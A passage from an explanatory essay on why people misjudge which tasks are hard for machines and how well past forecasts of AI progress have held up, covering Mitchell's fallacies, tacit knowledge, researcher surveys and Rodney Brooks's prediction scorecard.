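| Naming objects in photographs | Old | Easy, once people had labelled the pictures | About human level by 2015 |
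| Designing useful tests of AI | New | None | Poor in November 2026 |
| Handling unfamiliar objects | Old | Slow, since each attempt takes a robot's time | Unreliable |

The results on photographs and test design both suggest that a task's difficulty for machines depends more on how easily answers can be checked than on how long the human skill has been evolving. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations for AI, and that METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People have been writing philosophy for less than three thousand years, so on Moravec's account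 it should be among the easier things to automate.

Other evidence supports this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, although performance on both improved at similar rates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons based on METR's method with figures that OpenAI and Google published for their internal research work. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated the METR-style horizons from other test scores, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but errors in the method are unlikely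 to explain all of such a large gap.

Automatic checking can't be the whole explanation either. Chess programs could always check who had won, but they still took about forty years to beat the world champion. A proof settling P versus NP would be as easy to check as any other, but nobody has found one. Predicting share prices is the best counterexample. There are decades of data, and every prediction can be checked by the next day, yet Narayanan rightly lists this as hard for everyone, because traders quickly exploit any pattern that somebody finds. Even when success can be checked automatically, the problem has to be solvable with the information, methods and computing power available.

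Evolution may still explain why some skills need so much data or checking. If Erdil is right, natural selection gave people very efficient ways to learn to see and handle things, and machines need a substitute for them. For photographs, the substitute was a large set of labelled pictures and a network design borrowed partly from animal brains. Developers of robot hands are still looking for one. The two explanations would then be compatible, but data and checking are more useful for prediction because, unlike the history of the human brain, they can change within a few years.

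Mathematics may provide the next test. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people insight, which 17 million lines of code don't do. By that standard, part of the work on the Riemann hypothesis remains, and no program can mark it, since someone has to read an explanation and say whether it helped. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expects distilling the ideas to take years. If AI produces a clear explanation within a few months instead, a lack of automatic marking is a smaller obstacle than METR's results suggest.

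## Why do people misjudge what will be hard for a machine?

Few people who predict what machines will do next ask how much data there is to learn from, or whether a program could check the answers. They mostly go by how hard the task seems to them. Mitchell traces overconfident forecasts of AI to four mistaken beliefs, which she calls fallacies:

- Success in one narrow task is a step towards general intelligence.
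- What is easy for people is easy for machines, and what is hard for people is hard for machines.
- A program has an ability because researchers named part of it, or the test it passed, after that ability.
- Intelligence is all in the brain and doesn't need a body.

In a March 2021 talk, Mitchell added to her list the belief that intelligence can exist in a pure form, without any particular creature's goals, biases and limits (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021, *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*). Researchers still dispute whether intelligence needs a body or human-like goals. The other beliefs on her list are habits of judgement. Mitchell documents them mainly with quotations, but psychologists and economists have run relevant experiments. Some of that research also points to a cause she does not list, the planning fallacy, which affects people's forecasts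 of their own work.

### Skills that people can't observe in themselves

Minsky explained this misjudgment by saying that "in general, we're least aware of what our minds do best." Someone who sees a mug on a kitchen counter doesn't notice their brain finding edges, discounting shadows or guessing the shape of the half hidden behind the kettle. Long division, by contrast, takes conscious effort at every step. According to Millhouse and colleagues, Minsky also observed that people tend to think effortful tasks need more intelligence than automatic ones, which would make seeing appear to need very little.

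Simon took this view to an extreme, saying that "everything of interest in cognition happens above the 100-millisecond level", which is the time it takes to recognise your mother. His research methods fit this view. He and Newell asked students to think aloud while solving logic problems, and designed their general problem solver to take similar steps. They could only copy steps the students could describe, and no student could describe how they recognised the symbols on the page.

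In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed how little people may know about the causes of their own choices. In one experiment they asked 52 shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied it could have mattered. In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then named a detergent. Such pairs doubled the share of students who gave the related answer, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Students explained their choice of Tide by saying that it was the best-known brand or that they liked the box.

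This is good evidence that people invent reasons without realising it. It doesn't directly show that they underestimate how much work their brains do, or how hard that work is to program. Simon also had a reasonable defence of his method. In 1980 he and Anders Ericsson argued that people report their thoughts fairly accurately if they speak while solving a problem instead of explaining themselves afterwards. But this applies only to conscious thoughts, so such reports don't help explain how people recognise a mug.

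Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale studied something closer to the problem that programmers face. In 2002 they asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as a zip, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. The participants rated themselves again after writing a step-by-step explanation of how some of the devices worked, and once more after answering a harder question, such as how to pick the lock. Their ratings fell by roughly a point on average. Ratings dropped little or not at all when people had to retell the plot of a film or explain how to bake biscuits. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People know what a zip does and can see its parts, and they mistake this for knowing how it works.

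Anyone who writes a vision program has to explain every step of seeing, because a computer can't fill in the steps they leave out. Papert's plan to find regions, trace their outlines and match them to a list of known objects probably seemed like an adequate explanation of seeing until people tried to program it.

AI researchers have known about this problem for decades. A 2021 blog post, *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, replies to Mitchell that the field has absorbed the lesson, so the lesson explains early failures in computer vision better than it explains current forecasts. Some people may now apply it too broadly. In 2021 Mitchell listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, along with making sense of a scene and walking down a crowded pavement. ChatGPT, which can carry on a conversation, appeared about a year and a half later. "Easy things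 are hard" is a better rule than the one it replaced, but it is still based on what people find easy or hard.

### Tacit knowledge and learning from examples

Tacit knowledge is knowledge a person uses but cannot put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described it in 1966 with the phrase "We can know more than we can tell." You can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but you probably couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

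In 2014 the economist David Autor used this idea to explain which jobs computers had taken over. A programmer had to state a procedure before a computer could follow it, so computers replaced people in routine work that follows explicit rules, such as bookkeeping and repetitive factory jobs. Computers were much less able to replace people who persuade clients or clean hotel rooms, because nobody could write down the procedures for those tasks. Autor thought this helped explain why employment had grown in well-paid professional work and low-paid service work while many jobs in between disappeared.

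This barrier is much weaker for a machine that learns from examples. The people who sorted ImageNet's photographs only had to label a beagle correctly, without explaining how they recognised it, and training found weights that gave the same answers. A Go program can learn even without human examples, because it can play against itself and the rules determine who won. Autor discussed learning from examples as a way round the problem. He also pointed out that people can simplify a machine's surroundings so that it needs less tacit knowledge, as shippers did when they adopted packages that suction cups could grip.

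A lack of stated rules is therefore no longer a good sign that a task will be hard to automate. People can't give complete rules for writing a persuasive paragraph or tidying a living room. Language models write fluently, but Figure's robots put away all the toys in only 40% of their attempts. Machines can learn to write from text people have already produced, while people seldom record what their hands do when they tidy a room.

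Learning from examples also made it harder to tell what a machine can do. With an expert system like R1, a programmer could check whether there was a rule for a particular case. The knowledge in a language model is spread over billions of weights, and even its developers can't read most of it. They have to test the model on some tasks and guess how it will do on others.

### Expecting machines to have human strengths and weaknesses

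People often judge what will be hard for a machine by what they know about other people. Someone who can do calculus can almost certainly add, so you don't need to check.

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested whether people expect machines to struggle with the same problems that people do. Human volunteers and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) were given 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT got 82% right and the volunteers averaged 67%, but ChatGPT was no more likely to fail the problems that many people failed than those that few people failed. New participants, rewarded for accuracy, then predicted how either a person or ChatGPT would do on particular problems. For each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, the 222 participants judging a person lowered their estimate of success by 6.5 points. The 911 judging ChatGPT lowered theirs by 3.2 points,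 although the correct adjustment was zero.

Participants also saw whether ChatGPT had solved one other problem. They lost more confidence if it had failed an easy problem than a hard one, and gained more if it had solved a hard one. This makes sense when judging a person, because failing an easy problem is a strong sign of low ability. But for GPT-3.5 on these problems, failing an easy one was no stronger a sign of low ability than failing a hard one.

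It wasn't foolish of participants to start from human difficulty, since they had little else to go on. A longer experiment gave them a chance to learn. They made 60 choices between a person and an AI, and after each choice they found out whether the one they had picked succeeded. The problems came in two colours, with these success rates:

| Problems | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Blue (easy for people) | 78% | 66% |
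| Green (hard for people) | 23% | 66% |

The best policy is to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI. This policy succeeds 72% of the time if there are equally many of each, while using the AI for everything succeeds 66% of the time. When the AI had a name and its answers appeared letter by letter as if someone were typing, 34% of the 59 participants ended up using it for everything, and 55% found the best policy. When the experimenters presented it as a nameless "black box" to 58 participants, 15% ended up using it for everything and 73% found the best policy. The groups were small, but the result suggests that people are less likely to expect a machine to perform like a human when it looks less human.

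Dreyfuss and Raux also showed 905 current or expecting parents some useless answers from a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. Some were mistakes a person might make, as if someone asked which car seat to buy and was told where in the car to install it. Others were stranger, as if the reply had named a brand of baby food. Parents who saw the strange mistakes lost more trust, although other parents had rated both kinds of answer as equally useless. Afterwards, 39% of them asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more human mistakes. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, so the strange mistakes were a poor guide to its quality.

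Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise across many subjects. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. This produced 18,972 examples from 79 kinds of task. Most random pairs of questions changed nobody's mind, so the researchers used a program to find pairs that would. Wrong answers tended to change people's estimates more often than right ones.

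The researchers then trained a small language model to predict people's estimates, and scored those estimates against the real answers of eight models:

$$\text{score} = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, $b$ is the estimated chance that it answers correctly, and $\alpha$ is how many times more a wrong answer matters than a right one. The total is divided by the highest possible total, so a perfect score is 1. With $\alpha = 1$, GPT-4 came first with 0.569. With $\alpha = 99$, which suits someone who uses a model only when at least 99% sure of it, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, behind even the small model Alpaca, which scored 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes are serious.

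That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. When $\alpha$ is 99, the score depends almost entirely on how doubtful people were about the questions a model got wrong. The figures imply that people would have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly and Alpaca about 61%, a difference that could be random. The score also doesn't reward GPT-4 for getting fewer questions wrong. The examples of failed generalisation are more convincing. One large model correctly tracked the positions of players in a soccer match, then failed a nearly identical question in which the players started in different positions.

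*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found less evidence that people project human difficulty onto machines. In the experiment, 577 Americans saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, which paid 50 cents for each success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 21 cents after five. The difficulty of the diagrams the tool got wrong made little difference. Participants bid 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

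These participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty, so they could easily work out where the tool failed. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind a machine having weaknesses a human wouldn't have, if those weaknesses are clear. People rely on calculators, for example, even though a person who could multiply that well but couldn't speak would be very strange. The weaknesses of language models are harder to learn. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model can answer one question correctly and then confidently give a wrong answer to a similar-looking one. An earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), found that people expected an AI's abilities at different tasks to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

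### How good a guide is human difficulty?

Machines sometimes fail at the same tasks as people. If they usually did, judging a task's difficulty for a machine by its difficulty for a person would do little harm. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* found that models, like people, reason less well when a logic problem is abstract or contradicts everyday knowledge. This is probably because the models learned from text that people wrote.

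*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) compared 32 models on addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information. The models generally did worse as questions got harder for people. But they also made mistakes on easy questions, so there was almost no level of difficulty at which people could safely stop checking the answers. For example, a model that can add very long numbers may fail at "Add 3913 and 92". GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, and little on easy ones. Newer models can do such sums, but developers who work on the hardest problems may still leave some easy ones unsolved.

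Results for newer models vary by subject. In competition mathematics, *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of about −0.52 between how hard problems were for people and how often models got them right, where −1 would be a perfect match. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models, up to GPT-5, on reading tests, college entrance questions and a medical licensing exam. The questions the models got wrong only weakly matched the ones students found hard, and many that were hard for students were trivial for the models. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a review of AI systems that mark short school answers, found that the questions on which human markers disagreed weren't reliably the ones the AI marked badly.

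Within a subject, a task's difficulty for people is therefore a reasonable first guess at its difficulty for machines, as it was for METR's software tasks. But it is a bad way to decide where a machine can work without supervision, and it is little help in predicting whether machines will learn to do mathematics before housework.

### First steps

The first-step fallacy is the mistake of treating any success in a narrow task as progress along a continuous road to general intelligence. Bar-Hillel coined the term, and Hubert Dreyfus made it well known. Dreyfus complained that AI researchers believed they had been "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI", so that every improvement counted as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

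It is reasonable to infer a person's wider ability from their skill at one hard task. A child who learns chess unusually fast will probably do well at other things too. IBM's Deep Blue could beat the world chess champion, and the press welcomed it as the first step of an AI revolution, but it could do nothing except play chess. IBM later called its quiz program Watson "a first step into cognitive systems", and by 2020 people were describing GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, as a step towards general intelligence.

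The 2021 *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”* accepts that the fallacy is real but argues that Mitchell was wrong to treat GPT-3 as one more example. Even success at games had some wider use, since DeepMind soon adapted the methods behind its Go program to other games. GPT-3 was far more general. Its developers had trained it only to predict the next word, yet it could translate, answer questions and write simple programs. The reviewer guesses that chess covers 0.001% of general intelligence and that GPT-3 covered 1%. By that estimate, GPT-3 covered a thousand times as much as chess, and a further hundredfold increase would cover all of general intelligence.

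The reviewer was right about the main point, although the percentages are invented and 1% is still almost nothing on an ordinary scale. Models of the same kind, with more computing power and more training, later wrote software and helped prove theorems. Networks trained on pictures and text are now the starting point for many robots. Someone who dismissed GPT-3 because Deep Blue and Watson had not led to further progress would have missed the most important advance in the field.

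Dreyfus was right that one success doesn't prove there is a path to further progress, but there may still be one. A better test is whether the system can do things its developers didn't build it to do. GPT-3 could, unlike Deep Blue. Figure's household robots are somewhere in between, because the same human video helped with three chores, but Figure used a separate version of the model for each.

### Misleading names and selected videos

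In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised his colleagues for using what he called wishful mnemonics. A programmer might name the main part of a program "UNDERSTAND", and readers, and the programmer most of all, would assume that it understood something. He recommended a name like "G0034", so that the programmer would have to convince people by showing what the program did.

Mitchell finds that people in modern AI also describe machines with words for human abilities. An IBM executive said that Watson could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and a DeepMind researcher said that the company's Go program "thought it would win". The names of tests can be misleading too. Machines beat the human scores on tests with "reading comprehension" and "language understanding" in their titles, and headlines announced that computers were getting better than people at reading.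 The tests covered only a small part of what people mean by reading, and machines could sometimes pass by using shortcuts.

It is less clear how much such words affect what people believe. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 people seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Some versions described the systems in human terms, with phrases such as "think and make the decisions they do", and others gave the same information without them. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about AI, including whether it would match doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years. The wording made little or no difference. Another 97 people read warnings about catastrophic risks from AI, and their views did change, so the experiment could detect such changes.

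This result counts against the idea that a few words normally used for humans mislead an article's readers much. It doesn't rule out a gradual effect over years, and the experiment didn't test AI researchers, the group McDermott worried about most. The black-box experiment found a clearer effect, but its AI also had a name and seemed to type.

Dismissive descriptions can also mislead people. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) warns against both treating models as human-like minds and dismissing what they can do as "mere parroting". It recommends asking which tasks a system can do reliably. People can also underestimate models by comparing them with an ideal person. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* repeated an experiment in which people had understood short, tricky statements better than language models. In the original experiment, people could look back at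 the statements while answering. When the researchers made rereading harder, people scored lower than several of the models, and GPT-5 got everything right.

Videos of robots mislead in a simpler way, because a company can choose which attempt to show. A robot that succeeds only 3% of the time will succeed at least once in a hundred attempts with a probability of

$$1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 0.95$$

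The robot's makers can therefore almost always get their video, and viewers will naturally assume that the robot usually succeeds, as a person filmed doing the same thing probably would. Newman suggests asking which difficulties the scene allowed the robot to avoid. He thinks public competitions such as the World Humanoid Robot Games are more informative because the organisers can't hide the failures, and there were many spectacular ones.

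People like to share chatbots' absurd mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", but seldom share their routine correct answers. If people also treat failure at an easy task as proof of low ability, a few screenshots could make a capable model look useless.

### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. In 1994 the psychologist Roger Buehler and his colleagues asked 37 students when they would finish their final-year theses. On average the students predicted 34 days, or 49 days if everything went as badly as it possibly could. They took about 55 days on average, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted.

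In related experiments, Buehler's team asked students to think aloud as they made predictions. Most described how they would do the work and hardly mentioned how long earlier work had taken. Such a plan includes only the steps a person can think of and leaves no time for an illness or a broken printer. When the researchers made students connect their past experience with the present task, their predictions became much more realistic.

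Researchers plan in a similar way, but they may not know what most of the steps are. Papert could list regions, outlines and names in his plan for the summer, but he couldn't allow time for methods that nobody had invented. The *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* suggests that researchers also expect progress to continue at its early pace, when they should expect each further gain to take more effort.

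However, the students' error is too small to account for the famous forecasts. Their theses took about 1.6 times as long as they expected. If Simon's twenty-year forecast had been off by the same factor, machines could have done any human job by the early 1990s. Papert allowed about two months for a program that could name objects such as tools and cups, but the field needed 46 years, more than 250 times as long. The students had at least written long essays before and knew what a finished thesis looked like.

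The planning fallacy also can't explain forecasts that were too late. The students in Buehler's study underestimated their own completion times but not other people's, and most of the experts who were surprised by fluent language or research mathematics weren't working on those projects. Many of them probably expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unproven for decades because the best mathematicians had failed to prove it. Those failures were a reasonable measure of how hard the problem was for people, but not for a machine that could try thousands of approaches and have a program check each proof.

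## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) expected AI forecasts to be poor. They argued that people are fairly good at estimating when a video game will be finished, because it mainly takes a lot of work, but that nobody could sensibly predict when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved, which happened fourteen years later. A proof needs an insight, and human-level AI might need several. AI forecasters also get almost no feedback, since the dates they predict are usually decades away.

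They checked this against 257 predictions about AI, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected from publications since 1950 for the Singularity Institute, a group concerned about the dangers of advanced AI. Of these, 95 included a date for roughly human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint if forecasters gave a range, the year with a 50% chance if they gave one, and the median answer for a group of experts. If someone gave a date only for AI somewhat below or above human level, he used that date without adjusting it.

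The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. The most common forecast, made in 34 of the 95 predictions, was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. One explanation is that this is near enough to make the work seem important, but far enough away that the forecaster won't soon look foolish. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they rejected the theory.

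Their best-known finding, that experts and non-experts predicted much the same dates, was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced it to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model or an argument, so Brooks and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

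| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

So experts differed from outsiders, although the groups are small and the table doesn't show who was more accurate. The cluster also comes largely from futurists and people trying to build general AI, who had the most reason to expect it.

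The sample has other problems. MIRI, as the Singularity Institute is now called, warned that people who thought AI was imminent were more likely to publish a date. Of the 65 individual forecasts Muehlhauser examined from the collection, 46 came from three sources: a handful of early AI scientists, a circle of futurists who knew each other from 1990s mailing lists, and one blogger's series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Armstrong and Sotala also noticed that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest. But a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had passed, so the failed group leaves out most of the cautious ones.

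### The researchers who gave no date

A few people made the bold predictions of 1958 to 1967. According to Muehlhauser, the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how fast the field would progress, so nobody knows what most researchers expected.

The optimists were less consistent than their famous quotations suggest. In 1961, the year after his confident forecast on television, Shannon told a panel that attempts to simulate thought had met with "but qualified success". He thought that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer that would be very hard to invent. By 1970 Good had moved his forecast from 1978 to about 1994. In 1977 McCarthy said AI would take "five to 500 years".

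The common story that AI researchers have always promised human-level machines in twenty years is unfair to most of them. One collection of forecasts contains only three dated predictions of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. The 1980s AI boom was mostly about expert systems that businesses could use. AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" at a 1984 meeting, where they warned each other about inflated expectations.

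### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey reduces this problem because it also reaches people who would never publish a prediction. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017) reports a 2016 survey sent to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The 352 who answered had similar careers and backgrounds to those who didn't, but they may have had stronger views. Grace repeated the survey in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which expanded the pool to researchers who had published in any of six venues.

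Each time, they asked one group when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another group when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. These are the years by which the combined answers gave a 50% chance:

| Survey | People who took part | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | About 740 | 2060 | 2164 |
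| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The two dates are 69 to 104 years apart. They should be close together, because a machine that can do every task in a surgeon's day can do most or all of a surgeon's job. People in the second group had first thought about particular jobs, including their own, which may have made full automation seem more remote. Some may also have been thinking of physical work, or of when employers would use the machines, which they were asked to ignore.

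Other changes in wording also affected the forecasts. In 2023, respondents asked to name the year with a 50% chance of machines doing every task gave an average answer of 17 years ahead. Those asked for the chance for particular years gave answers that implied 34 years. Forecasts also varied by where researchers had studied. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia expected such machines in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. Few respondents seem to have had a settled view.

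*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey conducted in 2019, gave 2060 as the date for human-level AI, so the combined forecast hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved thirteen years earlier in a single year, during which ChatGPT was released.

### Laundry, Go and theorems

Human-level AI hasn't arrived by these definitions, so nobody can score the predicted dates yet. But in 2016 Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower milestones, and many of those have now been achieved or have reached their predicted dates.

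| Milestone | Expected in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at the video game Angry Birds | 2019 | Not done by 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Done in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Apparently still not done |
| Write a school history essay that gets high grades | 2026 | Done by about 2023 |
| Beat the best Go players after practising on no more games than they have played | 2034 | Not done by 2023 |
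| Routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | Largely done in 2026 |

The Go milestone required a program to learn the game as efficiently as a person, which researchers rightly treated as much harder than beating a champion. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten one a few weeks before the survey, but it had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while its opponent had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. The theorem entry includes the word "largely" because the program was also supposed to choose what to prove.

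The essayist Scott Alexander graded the whole list in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023. He thought the 2016 forecasts were about right, with as many too early as too late, and was especially impressed that researchers had dated the school essay to exactly 2023. But Grace and colleagues published a date of 2026. Alexander presumably summarised the same answers differently. By the published dates, at least eight of the eleven milestones he counts as reached came early, while a few, such as laundry, were overdue.

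He was much harder on the 2022 survey, which repeated the same questions even where AI had already reached the milestone. Respondents expected a program to be good enough to win at poker in 2027, eight years after one had beaten leading professionals. By 2023 Alexander counted nine milestones as reached, all of them before the predicted dates. None could have been late, because the earliest date on the list was 2024. But researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon, and with 32 milestones that should happen about three times at most:

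$$32 \times 0.1 \approx 3$$

The eight surprises are not independent, because ChatGPT accounts for five of the nine milestones. The grading was also generous, since ChatGPT was credited with answering simple factual questions better than an expert when it still made mistakes about whether Romeo dies. Even so, many researchers seem not to have known what AI could already do outside their own speciality.

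Alexander suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. If so, the predicted date should move later as time passes, and it partly did. Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date of a typical milestone moved three years later, so after six years it was only three years closer. The older predictions may cluster at 16 to 25 years away for the same reason.

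### Language and mathematics came early

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, organised a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted how AI would do on several tests. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by mid-2022, but a Google model scored about 50%. They also underestimated progress on a broad exam of school and university subjects, though by less. They slightly overestimated how well programs would recognise pictures altered to fool them.

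The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 people, some of them specialists and others "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Specialists had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. They weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. Across all 38 questions with known answers, most of them not about AI, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that continued the current trend.

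The biggest error was about research mathematics. In the 2023 survey, researchers thought AI would need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, longer than for any of the 38 other tasks, but it took three. In 2025, the institute asked another panel of experts how likely it was that AI would solve such a problem by 2040, and opinions were still far apart. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of them put the chance at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at about 30% or less.

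In 2023, the researchers expected it to take 17 years to build a machine that could install the wiring in a new house, and another ten to build one that could solve a Millennium problem. When they named jobs they thought would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical". They seem to have judged the difficulty of a task by how much training a person needs to do it.

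Sceptics have made similar mistakes, as Mitchell did in her 2021 remarks on conversation and common sense. Those remarks weren't unusual at the time, and she was right to criticise her main target, the promises about driverless cars.

Hubert Dreyfus has a better record than his reputation among AI researchers suggests. Muehlhauser read his 1965 attack on the field and found it largely correct about the methods of the day, for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer following hand-written rules. Neural networks also run on digital computers, so readers who took him literally would have misjudged the AI systems that came later.

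### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving and electric cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. He predicted that most of the developments would happen "no earlier than" a certain year, and that others would happen "by" a certain year or "not in my lifetime".

Many readers found Rodney Brooks's forecasts too pessimistic in 2018, but he now thinks they were slightly too optimistic overall. He correctly predicted that driverless taxis would spread slowly. He said they would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028, and in 2025 Waymo served five major cities. He also did well in predicting that laboratories would not demonstrate a program that could keep track of a long conversation before 2023, and that working products would follow about two years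 later.

Brooks's most interesting success was partly luck, as he admits. He predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that someone had already published the key paper. Language models took off in 2023, and the paper that introduced the transformer dates from June 2017. But Brooks says he had no idea that language models would be the next big thing, and they fit his prediction only loosely because they are a form of deep learning. He also failed to foresee how often SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would fly. It had flown 46 times when he started forecasting and 582 times by the beginning of 2026, a counterexample to his view that complex machines spread slowly.

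Brooks's score benefits from how he words his predictions. Of his eighteen predictions about cars, only one has a "by" date as well as a "no earlier than" date. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event comes early, so a pessimist scores well when progress is slow, even if it is far slower than he expected. Brooks is open about this, and often points out that he expected things sooner than they came. He also chose his subjects sensibly. For example, he nearly predicted that Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew nothing about the market.

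Eight years later, the wording of some of Brooks's predictions no longer fits what has happened. He said that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Many passengers would say that Waymo already offers roughly that. Brooks doesn't count it, because remote staff help the cars. He has a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that look like what he predicted but fall short of what people originally meant. This is a fair point about what companies promised, but he dropped the objection to remote help for his prediction about 50 cities, which is right whether or not remotely assisted cars count.

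In mid-2026, Brooks retired his long tables of predictions in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026). He explains that few of the remaining predictions fall due soon and that many technologies have developed in directions nobody expected in 2018. He settled seven predictions early, including one that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. That left 19 open, five of them about things he doesn't expect in his lifetime. He will still review the three fields every January.

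Brooks expected the first laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps, in 2026 at the earliest. That prediction is still open. He wrote in the summer that there had been no such demonstration, and a few weeks later Figure ran a trial in thirty homes. Whether the trial counts as one depends on how cluttered a home has to be, and reporters thought those homes looked rather tidy.

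His newer predictions, which run to the start of 2036, will be even harder to score. He says that the dexterity of robots in regular use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands". Since he adds that it may improve markedly and still be pathetic, it is difficult to say what would prove him wrong. This is a common problem. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for old forecasts of ten years or more to check their accuracy, and found many too imprecise to judge.

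### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Recent forecasters have mostly avoided vague wording by predicting test scores. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey from AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of the year with what happened:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
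| Very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
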